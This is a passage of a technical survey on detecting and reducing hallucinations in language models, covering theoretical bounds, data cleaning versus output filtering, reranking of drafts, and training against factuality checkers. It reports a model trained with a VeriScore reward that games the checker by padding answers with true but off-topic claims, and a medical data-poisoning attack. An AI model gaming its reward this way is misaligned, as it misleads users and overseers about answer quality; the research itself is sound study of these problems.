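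An operator needs to know how well a detector will work with a fixed amount of training data, and the results can differ greatly. A detector in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) had an F1 of 0.01 after training on 2,100 labelled examples and 0.70 after 5,300. The theorem does not account for this difference, or for how many valid answers are lost when errors are reduced. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 per cent means discarding 52 per cent of the valid answers. In the notation used earlier, this filter has t = 0.48 and f of about 0.08.

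The two kinds of analysis can give very different results for birthdays. Each person has only one birthday, so a single correct example rules out every other date for that person. No candidate set therefore contains another, so Angluin's condition holds and correct examples alone are enough in the limit. But if a person's birthday is missing from the training data, a classifier has nothing to learn it from, and labelled errors hardly help because each rules out only one date.

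### Generating valid text and recognising it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect this difficulty to the generator's own error rate. They divide plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and define a classification test in which half the items come from valid training text and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can take this test if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's error rate as a generator then satisfies

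generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve the fit.

The factor of two comes from the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make. Each false statement it accepts has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the weight. If the classifier rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training text, a calibrated model must assign about a tenth of its probability to statements below the 1/|E| threshold. When errors greatly outnumber valid statements, nearly all of that probability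 goes to errors.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". A calibrated model that misclassifies 20 per cent of the test items must therefore generate errors at least 39 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues also show that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data.

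This seems to conflict with a 2024 theorem by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, which shows that a generator can always learn to produce only new, true statements, even where detection is impossible. In the number game, a generator that never repeats itself makes at most one mistake. But that generator is allowed to leave out most true statements, whereas the one in Kalai and colleagues' analysis has to reproduce the whole distribution of its training text. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives the extreme case of a model that never hallucinates because it always outputs "I am a language model".

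By the same inequality, an accurate, calibrated generator provides an accurate classifier, but a poor generator does not imply that every classifier is poor. Whether a classifier can catch the errors depends largely on why the generator fails. The open model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counted letters reliably, so a checker like R1 could catch such mistakes. But if a birthday is missing from the generator's training data, a checker trained on the same data will not know it either. It can at best recognise the question as unfamiliar and reject the answer.

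Withholding answers can still prevent errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Their bound does not apply to this system because it is not calibrated. Many generators combined with a filter that withholds answers are also uncalibrated, so the bound does not apply to them either.

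### The memory needed to reject unfamiliar claims

A checker that rejects unfamiliar claims has to remember the familiar ones. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, calculate how much memory this takes when the facts follow no pattern and are rare among plausible claims. In terms of the acceptance rates t and f, the minimum is

t log₂(t/f) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − f)) bits per fact.

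A checker that accepts 90 per cent of true statements (t = 0.9) needs 1.1 bits of memory per fact to keep its false-acceptance rate to 30 per cent, 5.5 bits for 1 per cent and 8.5 bits for 0.1 per cent. Eliminating false acceptances would take unlimited memory, unless the checker rejected everything.

The limit applies to any accept-or-reject decision based on stored knowledge, including a chain of checks by the same model. A separate checker can help if it has stored facts that the generator has not. But f in the formula is an average over all possible false claims, and a filter receives only those plausible enough for the generator to produce. A checker with similar training may well accept a larger share of these.

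A stricter threshold may not help a classifier separate facts from non-facts. Guo and Li prove that when memory is limited and training penalises wrong confidence scores by the usual logarithmic rule, the best strategy gives every fact the same high score and gives some non-facts that score too. They found a similar overlap in small networks trained on 15,145 random strings.

It is less clear how much the limit constrains a large model. Those networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a billion parameters could hold 5.5 bits on each of some 360 million facts, if they held nothing else. Guo and Li argue that far less capacity is available for facts because the parameters must also encode grammar and reasoning. When they fine-tuned a pretrained model on book numbers and random identifiers, it stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter.

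### Broader impossibility claims

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* surveys proofs, based on the halting problem and related arguments, that no computable model can verify every truth. These proofs rule out a universal checker but not an accurate one for a limited task such as describing cafés.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) proves impossibility only under certain conditions. It treats a model's internal components as bidders competing to influence an answer. When they contest a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can simultaneously report their knowledge truthfully, avoid adding confidence beyond what they supply, keep every relevant component involved and give the best available answer. A filter that withholds an answer gives up the last of these requirements, so the theorem does not rule it out.

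The theorem also does not establish that the output is false. In Karpowicz's worked example, a tiny model correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox" and still shows excess confidence. Treating two of the model's components as one in the analysis changes the measured excess but not the output. The measure therefore cannot provide a lower bound on factual errors or on a filter's false-acceptance rate.

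Karpowicz also proves that, under certain conditions, a program can check whether supplied evidence supports an answer. This differs from the problem that Karbasi and colleagues posed, in which the detector never has direct access to K. A filter that holds Cotto's record does have access to the relevant truths, at least for judging faithfulness. It can reject "city centre" without having seen that error, provided that it reads the sentence correctly. A checker that searches for evidence may find a page that puts Cotto at the riverside, which counts against the claim. If it finds nothing, it is in the same position as a detector given only correct examples, and cannot tell a false statement from a true one it has not yet seen.

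## Experiments comparing output filtering with cleaner training data

Cleaning the training data can remove more errors than filtering the output, even when the filter can check each text against the record it describes. Dušek and colleagues trained the same generator on noisy and on cleaned restaurant descriptions, and ran each version with and without a reranker. Cleaning alone left fewer errors than the best reranker alone, and using both left the fewest. However, nearly all of those errors were omissions. False statements were much rarer and followed a different pattern.

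### The restaurant task

The descriptions come from the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition that drew 62 systems from 17 institutions. A system receives a record with up to eight fields (name, type of venue, food, price range, customer rating, area, a nearby landmark and whether the place suits families) and has to express all of them in a sentence or two. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019) report in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* that crowd workers wrote about 50,000 example texts for two cents each. Automatic checks covered characters, length and repeated submissions, but did not compare a text's meaning with its record. For a fifth of the data, the workers saw pictures instead of written fields. This made their wording more natural, but they tended to leave out facts that are hard to draw, such as that the venue is a restaurant. The organisers estimate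 that about 40 per cent of the examples omit or add information.

The *slot error rate* measures such mistakes. A slot is a field of the record, and the rate is

(added values + missing values + wrong values) / all values in the records.

The faulty Cotto description wrongly puts the café in the city centre and omits its price, so two of the seven values are wrong or missing, a rate of 29 per cent. The rate across the original training set was 17.7 per cent.

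Dušek and colleagues cleaned the data with a script that used search patterns to recognise the usual ways of expressing each value. The script changed the records to match the texts, not the texts to match the records. In the Cotto example, it deleted the price and changed the area to "city centre". The new record may be wrong about the real café, but a generator trained on the pair now learns to write what its record contains.

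### Cleaning compared with reranking

The generator, TGen, is a small neural network that produces a list of likely drafts for each record. Without a reranker, it outputs the most probable draft. The learned reranker uses a classifier to infer which values each draft expresses, then picks the draft with the fewest mismatches with the record. The rule-based reranker works the same way but uses the cleaning script instead of a classifier. The table gives slot error rates on the original test records, averaged over five training runs. The middle rows show results for training data in which the script corrected only one kind of mismatch.

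| Training data | No reranker | Learned reranker | Rule-based reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.94% | 4.27% | 1.80% |
| Only added values corrected | 13.09% | 3.09% | 1.45% |
| Only missing values corrected | 2.61% | 0.53% | 0.24% |
| Fully cleaned | 0.97% | 0.12% | 0.03% |

On the original data, both rerankers chose from the same generator's drafts, so the gap between 4.27 and 1.80 per cent comes from the classifier's mistakes. The rule-based reranker picks drafts with the same script that counts the errors, so by that count it never chooses badly. Its remaining errors occur only where every draft on the list had one, which happened for about 72 of the 630 test records. A better classifier could not have prevented these errors, but cleaner data reduced them because the generator then wrote better drafts.

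The methods also work well together. On cleaned data, the learned reranker cut the error rate to an eighth of its level without reranking, compared with about a quarter on the original data. The classifier probably benefited from the cleaning too, since it learns to match texts with records.

Most of the gain came from correcting missing values, which suggests that TGen had learned to omit information because the people who wrote its training texts had done so. But cleaning also raised the number of distinct records in the training set from 4,862 to 8,362, and the more varied examples may have helped. When Dušek and colleagues repeated the test on cleaned records, which are more varied and harder, cleaning the training data alone still did better than the rule-based reranker alone, but by a smaller margin (error rates of 1.72 and 2.24 per cent). Cleaning helped a second system, SC-LSTM, only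 a little, reducing its error rate from 31.5 to 29.4 per cent.

### Omissions and false statements

Trained on the original data and used without a reranker, TGen made about 694 errors on the original test records, of which about 686 were omissions and fewer than 8 were added or wrong values. Cleaning the training data cut the omissions to 24 but raised the added and wrong values to about 18. With the original data, the rule-based reranker cut them to 2.

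These counts are small, but results were similar on the cleaned test records, which contain more values. There the generator produced 57 added or wrong values with neither method, 48 with cleaning alone, 53 with the learned reranker alone, 29 with the rule-based reranker alone, and 9 with cleaning and the rule-based reranker together. So for false statements, which are what most people mean by factual errors, the very accurate rule-based filter did better than cleaning. The ordinary learned filter did slightly worse than cleaning on these harder records and better on the original ones.

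### One script in three roles

A weakness of the experiment is that the same script cleaned the data, served as the better reranker and measured the errors, so any kind of error it consistently missed would make the results look better than they were. Dušek and colleagues therefore checked its accuracy by hand. In 200 cleaned training examples, the script's own slot error rate was 4.2 per cent, with at least one mistake in 39 of the examples. It was far more accurate on machine-written text, which uses more common phrasing, and misjudged only 2 of 400 outputs.

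The annotators also counted the generator's errors, and their counts confirm the benefit of cleaning. They found 22 omissions in 100 outputs from the system trained on the original data, and none in 100 from the system trained on fully cleaned data.

The evidence for the rule-based reranker is weaker, because all 400 hand-checked outputs came from systems with the learned one. If the script misses an omission, it counts the draft as error-free and the rule-based reranker is likely to choose it, so the script's mistakes should be more common among the drafts that reranker selects. The script also misjudged about 0.07 per cent of the values in the hand-checked outputs, which is more than the 0.03 per cent error rate it gave the best system. The difference between 0.12 and 0.03 per cent may therefore not be real.

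The hand checks show an advantage of cleaning the training data. About a fifth of the cleaned examples still contained a mistake, yet the generator trained on them had an error rate below 1 per cent. Scattered mistakes in training data seem to average out to some extent, whereas a filter's mistakes directly affect the text that readers see.

### Better generators need less cleaning

TGen learned to write from the restaurant data alone. Juraska and Walker (2021), in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, fine-tuned T5 and BART, two models pretrained on large amounts of general text, on the uncleaned restaurant data. The models' error rates were 2.85 to 3.94 per cent when they output the most probable of ten drafts. Choosing among the ten with hand-written rules lowered the rates to 0.02 to 0.03 per cent.

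Here too, the same rules chose the drafts and measured the errors, but Juraska and Walker also tested a reranker that does not use them. It infers which fields a draft has left out from the generator's attention weights, which indicate the parts of the record that most influence each word. Its error rate, measured by the hand-written rules, was 0.04 to 0.08 per cent, so using the rules for both purposes explains little of the improvement. However, the attention method cannot detect content that has no connection with the record.

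These rates are not strictly comparable with TGen's, because Juraska and Walker also count repeated values. Still, reranking alone brought the pretrained models to about the level that TGen reached only with both cleaned data and a reranker. A complete draft was nearly always among the ten, so a lack of complete candidates no longer limited the filter. Juraska and Walker did not train on cleaned data, but their rate of 0.02 per cent left almost no room for improvement.

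### Evidence from large language models

The full design compares original and cleaned training data, each with and without a filter. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat it on a large language model. The closest experiments compare filtering with training for factuality, and several of them use a filter to create the training examples.

Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, studied translation from English into five languages. They ran a detector over millions of translations from a 7-billion-parameter model and collected the badly wrong ones, many of which repeated a phrase repeatedly. For each of these, they generated 40 new translations and kept the best. They then trained the model to prefer the repaired translation to the bad one. This training cut the hallucination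 rate from 0.127 to 0.005 per cent. Applying the same repair method as a filter to the original model's output reduced the rate to 0.002 per cent.

The filter was slightly better, but Tang and colleagues prefer training because a filter has to check every translation and redo the bad ones while the user waits. Their detector, like the restaurant script, selected the training examples, triggered the filter and measured the result. When they lowered its threshold to count milder errors, the reduction from training shrank from 96 to 75 per cent. They also tried ordinary training on the repaired translations without contrasting them with the bad ones, which is closer to cleaning the data. This reduced the rate to only 0.078 per cent.

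Training reduced errors more than filtering did in a test on hospital notes. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026), clinicians counted the errors in patient summaries without knowing which system wrote them. Llama-3.1-8B made 29 errors with prompting alone. Rewriting its summaries using an error detector reduced this to 22, and training the model to prefer such rewrites reduced it to 15.

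Training the model on summaries written by clinicians raised the count to 57, probably because of a mismatch like the one in the restaurant data. Clinicians know things about a patient that are not in the notes the model receives, so the model learns from their summaries to add unsupported details.

The trained model's advantage did not extend to contradictions. Its unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, but it contradicted the notes eight times, as often as before. One version of the rewriting filter left five contradictions and the other left one. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) built the benchmark from only 20 patient records, so a difference of a few errors may be chance.

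In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), the filter contributed more than the training. Probes flagged doubtful claims as Gemma-3-12B wrote, and the model then retracted or corrected them within the text. This reduced hallucinations by roughly 30 per cent without further training. Prasad and colleagues also trained the model with rewards for good corrections. The trained model produced 10 per cent fewer hallucinations with the probes off and 58 per cent fewer with them on. The 10 per cent is a poor guide to what training can do, though, because the model was rewarded for correcting errors rather than avoiding them.

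Withholding answers makes the comparison harder, because each method withholds a different number of correct ones. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) compared a filter with a training method called VeriFY. The filter draws several answers to a trivia question and withholds them if they disagree. VeriFY teaches a model to ask itself a related question, answer again and withhold its answer if the two attempts conflict.

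| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, unchanged | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, filter | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, VeriFY | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | 79.9% | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, filter | 58.4% | 2.1% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, VeriFY | 75.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |

For Gemma, training was slightly better on both measures. For Llama, the filter removed most of the wrong answers but also more than a quarter of the correct ones. If a correct answer scores 1 and a missing one 0, the filter is best for Llama only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 2.3. VeriFY is best when the penalty is between 0.8 and 2.3, and the unchanged model is best when it is below 0.8.

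### Where cleaning cannot replace a filter

The simplest argument for filtering is that it works on models their users cannot retrain. Even a model's owner may not want to retrain it for each new kind of error, since full retraining also changes its general behaviour, as *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) points out.

Cleaning was also unusually easy in the restaurant experiment, because a script could change the record to match the text. Nobody can change a news article or a patient's notes that way, so someone has to rewrite the faulty text or discard the example. Finding the faults requires a checker much like the one a filter needs.

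Even a small amount of bad training data can do harm, so cleaning would have to be almost perfect to prevent it. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001 per cent of a model's training data. Harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. The report of the experiment, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), proposes checking outputs against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. According to the review, this filter caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful responses, and 81.3 per cent of its flags were correct.

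Some errors were never in the training data. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning in which a model reasons at length before answering and only the final answer earns a reward. If the answer is right, training also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning. After training, six open models picked out those false statements in a multiple-choice test more often, by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions they had not trained on. The increase was almost as large for statements that the model had retracted a moment later.

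A multiple-choice test does not show how often the models would repeat these statements to a user. But the effect would still occur even if the questions and reference answers were flawless. Checking the reasoning during training might prevent it, though Atmakuru and Goyal warn that this would be expensive and that penalising every false guess could discourage the trial and error that makes long reasoning useful.

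## Experiments that choose the best of several drafts

Reranking can look far more effective when measured by the classifier it uses than when judged by people. DataTuner, a system built by Harkous and colleagues, moves drafts that its classifier labels accurate to the top of the list. On one dataset, this raised the share of texts that the classifier accepted by 11.3 percentage points, but the share that human raters judged accurate rose by only 0.7 points.

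### How DataTuner works

DataTuner generates text from structured data. Harkous and colleagues tested it on four datasets: the cleaned restaurant descriptions, ViGGO (remarks about video games), WebNLG (short texts about facts from a public database), and LDC2017T10 (sentences from news broadcasts and blogs). In LDC2017T10, the input is a graph of each sentence's meaning.

The generator is a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, pretrained on general text. Harkous and colleagues fine-tuned it on records followed by their descriptions, computing the loss only on the description. They also tagged each token of the record with the field it belongs to, which helps the generator distinguish a price from a place name.

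The classifier is a 355-million-parameter version of RoBERTa, another pretrained model. It reads a record and a text and picks one of five labels. A program makes all the classifier's training examples from the generator's training pairs.

| Label | How the program makes an example |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Keep the original text |
| Omission | Remove the shortest sentence |
| Repetition | Copy a random sentence and insert it before another one |
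| Hallucination | Insert a random sentence from another record's text |
| Value error | Pick a value that appears word for word in both record and text, and replace it in the text with another value from the record |

Harkous and colleagues had the program remove the shortest sentence so that the classifier would learn to notice small omissions. But the program always removes a whole sentence, while the faulty Cotto description left out only a phrase about the price. Some of the "accurate" examples may also contain errors, because they are the original texts, and nobody had filtered the WebNLG and LDC2017T10 texts for mismatches with their records.

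DataTuner produces drafts with *beam search*, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. DataTuner keeps five. The classifier then labels the five finished drafts, and the system releases the most probable draft labelled accurate. If no draft is labelled accurate, it releases the most probable one overall, although an operator could withhold it instead. Applying the classifier at every step of the search brought almost no further gain in accuracy.

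On synthetic errors, the classifier's F1, averaged over the five labels, was 97 or 98 per cent on every dataset. It did less well on real text. Two of the paper's authors labelled 120 texts per dataset, some written by people and some by machines, and the classifier matched their labels on 87.5 to 92.5 per cent. These percentages are not directly comparable with the F1 scores, because they concern only whether a text is accurate, and because the sample deliberately included many texts on which the classifier and a set of hand-written rules disagreed. The classifier was still more accurate than the rules, which matched the labels on 73.3 to 88.3 per cent of the texts in the three datasets that had such rules.

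### The classifier's count and the raters' count

For each dataset, crowd workers compared 150 texts from each system with descriptions written by people, and a majority of three workers decided whether each text was accurate. Harkous and colleagues used these ratings and the classifier to measure how much the field tags, which change only the generator, and the reranking each improved DataTuner. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

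| Dataset | Field tags, by classifier | Field tags, by raters | Reranking, by classifier | Reranking, by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDC2017T10 | 4.7 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 0.7 |
| WebNLG | 7.8 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| ViGGO | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Restaurants | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The field tags produced at least as large a gain by the raters' judgments as by the classifier's, but reranking produced a smaller gain by the raters' judgments than by the classifier's on three of the four datasets. Careless rating would have shrunk both gains, so it does not explain the difference.

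The raters' figures are imprecise, since each of the 150 texts counts for 0.7 points. But a true gain of 11.3 points on LDC2017T10 would have meant about 17 additional accurate texts. Across all four datasets, reranking added 14 accurate texts out of 600, or 2.3 points, so it probably helps a little.

The classifier's count of improvements is inflated because reranking replaces a draft only when the classifier rejects it and accepts another. Every replacement therefore counts as an improvement, even if the old draft was right or the new one is wrong.

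Suppose that a generator writes two drafts per record, and that both are right for 80 per cent of records and both wrong for the rest. Reranking cannot change the accuracy, because it is 80 per cent whichever draft the system releases. A classifier that accepts 90 per cent of correct drafts (t = 0.9) and 30 per cent of wrong ones (f = 0.3) accepts the first draft for 78 per cent of records. If its verdicts on the two drafts are independent given the drafts' correctness, it accepts at least one of them for 89.4 per cent of records. Reranking therefore raises the classifier's acceptance rate by 11.4 points without improving accuracy.

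Counting the outputs that the classifier accepts overstates the improvement even when reranking works. If each draft independently has an 80 per cent chance of being right, reranking raises accuracy from 80 to 89.6 per cent, but the share that the classifier accepts rises nearly twice as much, from 78 to 95.2 per cent.

A different automatic checker avoids this bias but makes its own errors. On ViGGO, the hand-written rules accepted fewer texts with reranking (74.5 per cent) than without it (82.3 per cent), although the raters judged that reranking improved the texts.

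### Entailment classifiers on news summaries

People checked every result in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019), which tested whether entailment classifiers could pick the more accurate summaries of news articles. Each summary gets a sentence-by-sentence score of the kind described earlier. For a summary S with sentences s₁ to sₙ, it is

σ(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ max_d N(d, sⱼ),

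where N(d, sⱼ) is the classifier's probability that sentence d of the article entails summary sentence sⱼ. The raters used a stricter standard, under which one wrong sentence made the whole summary wrong. In a summary of four sentences, a false one can lower σ by at most a quarter, so a summary with one error can outscore a correct one whose sentences all get middling scores.

For each of 200 articles, Falke and colleagues took five drafts from a list of 100, and crowd workers labelled all 1,000 as correct or incorrect. For 107 of the articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries, so a perfect classifier would always have chosen a correct one. The generator's top-ranked draft was incorrect for 42.1 per cent of these articles, and a randomly chosen draft for 50.7 per cent.

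| Classifier | Wrong summaries chosen | Wrong replaced by right | Right replaced by wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| SSE | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

BERT, the only large pretrained model among the five, was clearly the best. It corrected just one more summary than InferSent but spoiled half as many, so nearly all of its advantage came from making fewer false rejections.

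However, when Falke and colleagues had ESIM choose among all 100 drafts for each of 100 new test articles, the share of wrong summaries rose from 26 to 29 per cent. They did not have the fine-tuned BERT model when they ran this evaluation, so it is not known whether its improvement would also have appeared on the test articles.

The test is weak evidence against reranking in general. ESIM had improved the validation result by only three summaries. On the test data it replaced 11 wrong summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with wrong ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The generator's first choices were also better on the test articles, with 74 right and 26 wrong, so the classifier had more good summaries to spoil and fewer bad ones to correct. The longer list of drafts may also have hurt, since it includes more wrong drafts that could score highest.

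One example shows how the classifiers failed. An article reported that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. One draft wrongly said that the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five classifiers gave this sentence a probability of at least 96 per cent. They gave a correct alternative between 34 and 99 per cent, and only BERT rated it above the incorrect sentence, at 99 per cent compared with 96.

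Almost every word of the false sentence appears in the article. Entailment classifiers are known to rely on such overlap as a shortcut, and summarisers often make this kind of mistake by joining phrases from different parts of a sentence. Falke and colleagues also blame the change of domain, because the classifiers were trained on general collections of sentence pairs, not on news. Decomposable attention was 86.4 per cent accurate on the collection it was trained on but did no better than chance at choosing summaries.

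### Checking the links between words

A classifier that checks units smaller than sentences may be less likely to accept a false sentence just because its words appear in the source article. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, check *dependency arcs*, the grammatical links between pairs of words. The false sentence about Fraser's home links "built" to "inspection". The article contains both words but does not say that anyone built the home for inspection.

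The classifier estimates the probability that the source supports each arc, and a sentence's score is the average over its arcs. Scoring sentences by their weakest arc gave very unstable results, even though, strictly, one unsupported arc makes a sentence wrong.

Goyal and Durrett took their training errors from a generator's real drafts. They had a paraphrasing model write ten versions of each of 20,000 sentences and assumed that the least probable versions contained the most mistakes. They labelled a dependency arc in one of the three least probable versions unsupported if it did not appear in the original sentence, a trusted paraphrase or the model's most probable version. These automatic labels matched their manual ones 82 per cent of the time.

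They also trained a classifier on artificial errors, made by swapping words of the same grammatical type. It was 98.5 per cent accurate on other errors of that kind but only 71.6 per cent accurate on arcs from the paraphrasing model's drafts. On sentences with correctly used synonyms, it accepted 29.6 per cent of the arcs, although all were labelled as supported. It had apparently learned to treat new wording as an error. The classifier trained on real drafts accepted 82.9 per cent of the same synonym arcs, and adding synonym examples to its training raised this to 96.0 per cent.

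Language models can now write more natural errors. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) prompts a model to rewrite a correct answer with two or three subtle mistakes while keeping it fluent and confident. But even these mistakes may be easier to detect than the ones models make unprompted. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tests whether reward models can find the accurate answer among four, was hardest when all the wrong answers contained unprompted errors. Reward models that did well on one version of the test also tended to do well on the others, so requested errors still seem useful for comparing classifiers.

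Goyal and Durrett tested their classifier on 373 pairs of summary sentences from Falke and colleagues' data, each with one right and one wrong sentence. It chose the right one 83.6 per cent of the time, about as often as people did (83.9 per cent). The five classifiers that Falke and colleagues tried chose correctly 57 to 68 per cent of the time.

Much of this improvement came from a better pretrained model, ELECTRA. When Goyal and Durrett trained ELECTRA to judge whole sentences in the usual way, it scored 82.0 per cent, getting only six fewer pairs right than the arc classifier. Its score varied widely during training and at its best exceeded the arc classifier's. Checking arcs helped more when both methods were trained on the same 42,000 examples, scoring 78.5 per cent against 68.8 per cent for judging whole sentences. On 100 pairs of paraphrases, both methods scored 79.0 per cent.

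These tests involve choosing between two sentences, which is easier than finding the best of 100 summaries. The arc classifier also cannot detect omissions, because it checks only what a draft contains. Goyal and Durrett note that it would give a high score to "In the morning" as a version of "In the morning, he goes jogging". A reranker with this weakness may favour drafts that omit information.

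### Overfitting to one measure

Choosing drafts by one automatic measure can raise scores on that measure alone. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) used BART to generate ten drafts for each article in XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. They used each of four measures separately to choose a draft, then scored the chosen drafts on all four.

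FactCC is a classifier trained on synthetic errors. DAE is a later version of the dependency-arc classifier. Its score here is an error rate, so lower is better. QuestEval generates questions about the summary and compares the answers with those found in the article. BS-Fact measures how similar the words of the summary are to those of the article.

| Draft chosen by | FactCC | DAE errors | QuestEval | BS-Fact |
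|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 23.0 | 63.5 | 37.1 | 89.5 |
| FactCC | 41.9 | 63.5 | 37.0 | 89.4 |
| DAE | 23.3 | 50.8 | 37.3 | 89.5 |
| QuestEval | 23.1 | 60.4 | 41.2 | 89.6 |
| BS-Fact | 22.1 | 56.3 | 38.0 | 90.2 |
| All four combined | 40.1 | 51.5 | 40.1 | 89.8 |

Choosing summaries by FactCC score nearly doubled that score but left the other three metrics unchanged. If the chosen summaries had been much more faithful, at least one of the other metrics should have improved. Choosing by BS-Fact was more useful because it also reduced the DAE error rate by 7 points.

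The combined measure, which Wan and colleagues fitted to human judgments of faithfulness, did well in every column. This is weak evidence, because the combined measure includes all four measures and so has the same bias as DataTuner's classifier. Human ratings of 200 summaries from each method are better evidence. Raters found no factual error in 43.5 per cent of the generator's first choices and 49.5 per cent of the summaries chosen by the combined measure. This 6-point gain was much smaller than the 17-point rise in FactCC. On a second dataset, 98 per cent of the summaries were already free of errors, so reranking could add almost nothing.

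Wan and colleagues also tried a method called *lookahead*, which applies BS-Fact during generation. Before choosing a word, it completes the summary in several ways and favours words that lead to faithful versions. The raters found no error in 56.5 per cent of these summaries, 7 points more than with reranking. Lookahead scored only 23.4 on FactCC, about the same as ordinary drafts, so anyone relying on FactCC would have picked the worse method. Lookahead can produce summaries that are not among the ten drafts, but it took 3 seconds per summary, compared with 0.77 for reranking by BS-Fact.

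Some recent experiments on reranking use language models as judges. *MAMM-Refine* (2025) has several models discuss which summary is most faithful. With two candidates, this improved accuracy by 7.7 per cent on one dataset and 3.2 per cent on another. The gains were smaller with three candidates.

Other experiments measure only part of the effect of reranking. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a detector chooses among ten solutions to each mathematics problem, but the test includes only problems that GPT-4o-mini had first answered wrongly. It therefore can't measure how often the detector would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The rate of such replacements was the main difference between the best classifier and the next best in the news experiment.

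### Training a generator against the checker

Training the generator to produce text that the checker accepts avoids having to check every draft, but it also gives the generator many more chances to learn errors that the checker misses. This can make drafts with those errors more common, whereas reranking can only select them from drafts that already exist.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the problem in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from the rewards those answers receive. Their checker, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims and looks for support for each claim in web search results. They varied the reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.

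| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share of claims supported | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Same, plus number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share supported, plus relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model in the third row gave the most accurate and most detailed answers, as measured by VeriScore. GPT-4o ranked it last because it had learned to add true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance removed most of this padding but slightly reduced accuracy.

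A simpler reward may be harder to exploit. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give an answer a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction with retrieved documents and 0 otherwise, so the model cannot raise its reward by padding a flawed answer with safe statements. With this reward, the share of false claims in long answers from Qwen3-4B fell by 43.0 per cent, compared with 29.1 per cent with a VeriScore reward. On the larger Qwen3-8B, the all-or-nothing reward lowered the score on a test of general helpfulness by 1.4 per cent, compared with 22.8 per cent for the VeriScore reward.

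Requiring two checkers to agree is another safeguard. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) generate two similar summaries of a document and score both with an entailment measure, SummaC, and a sentence-similarity measure, SBERTScore. They keep the pair only if both measures give the same summary the higher score, which removed 27 to 37 per cent of pairs. They then train the generator to favour the higher-scoring summary in each remaining pair.

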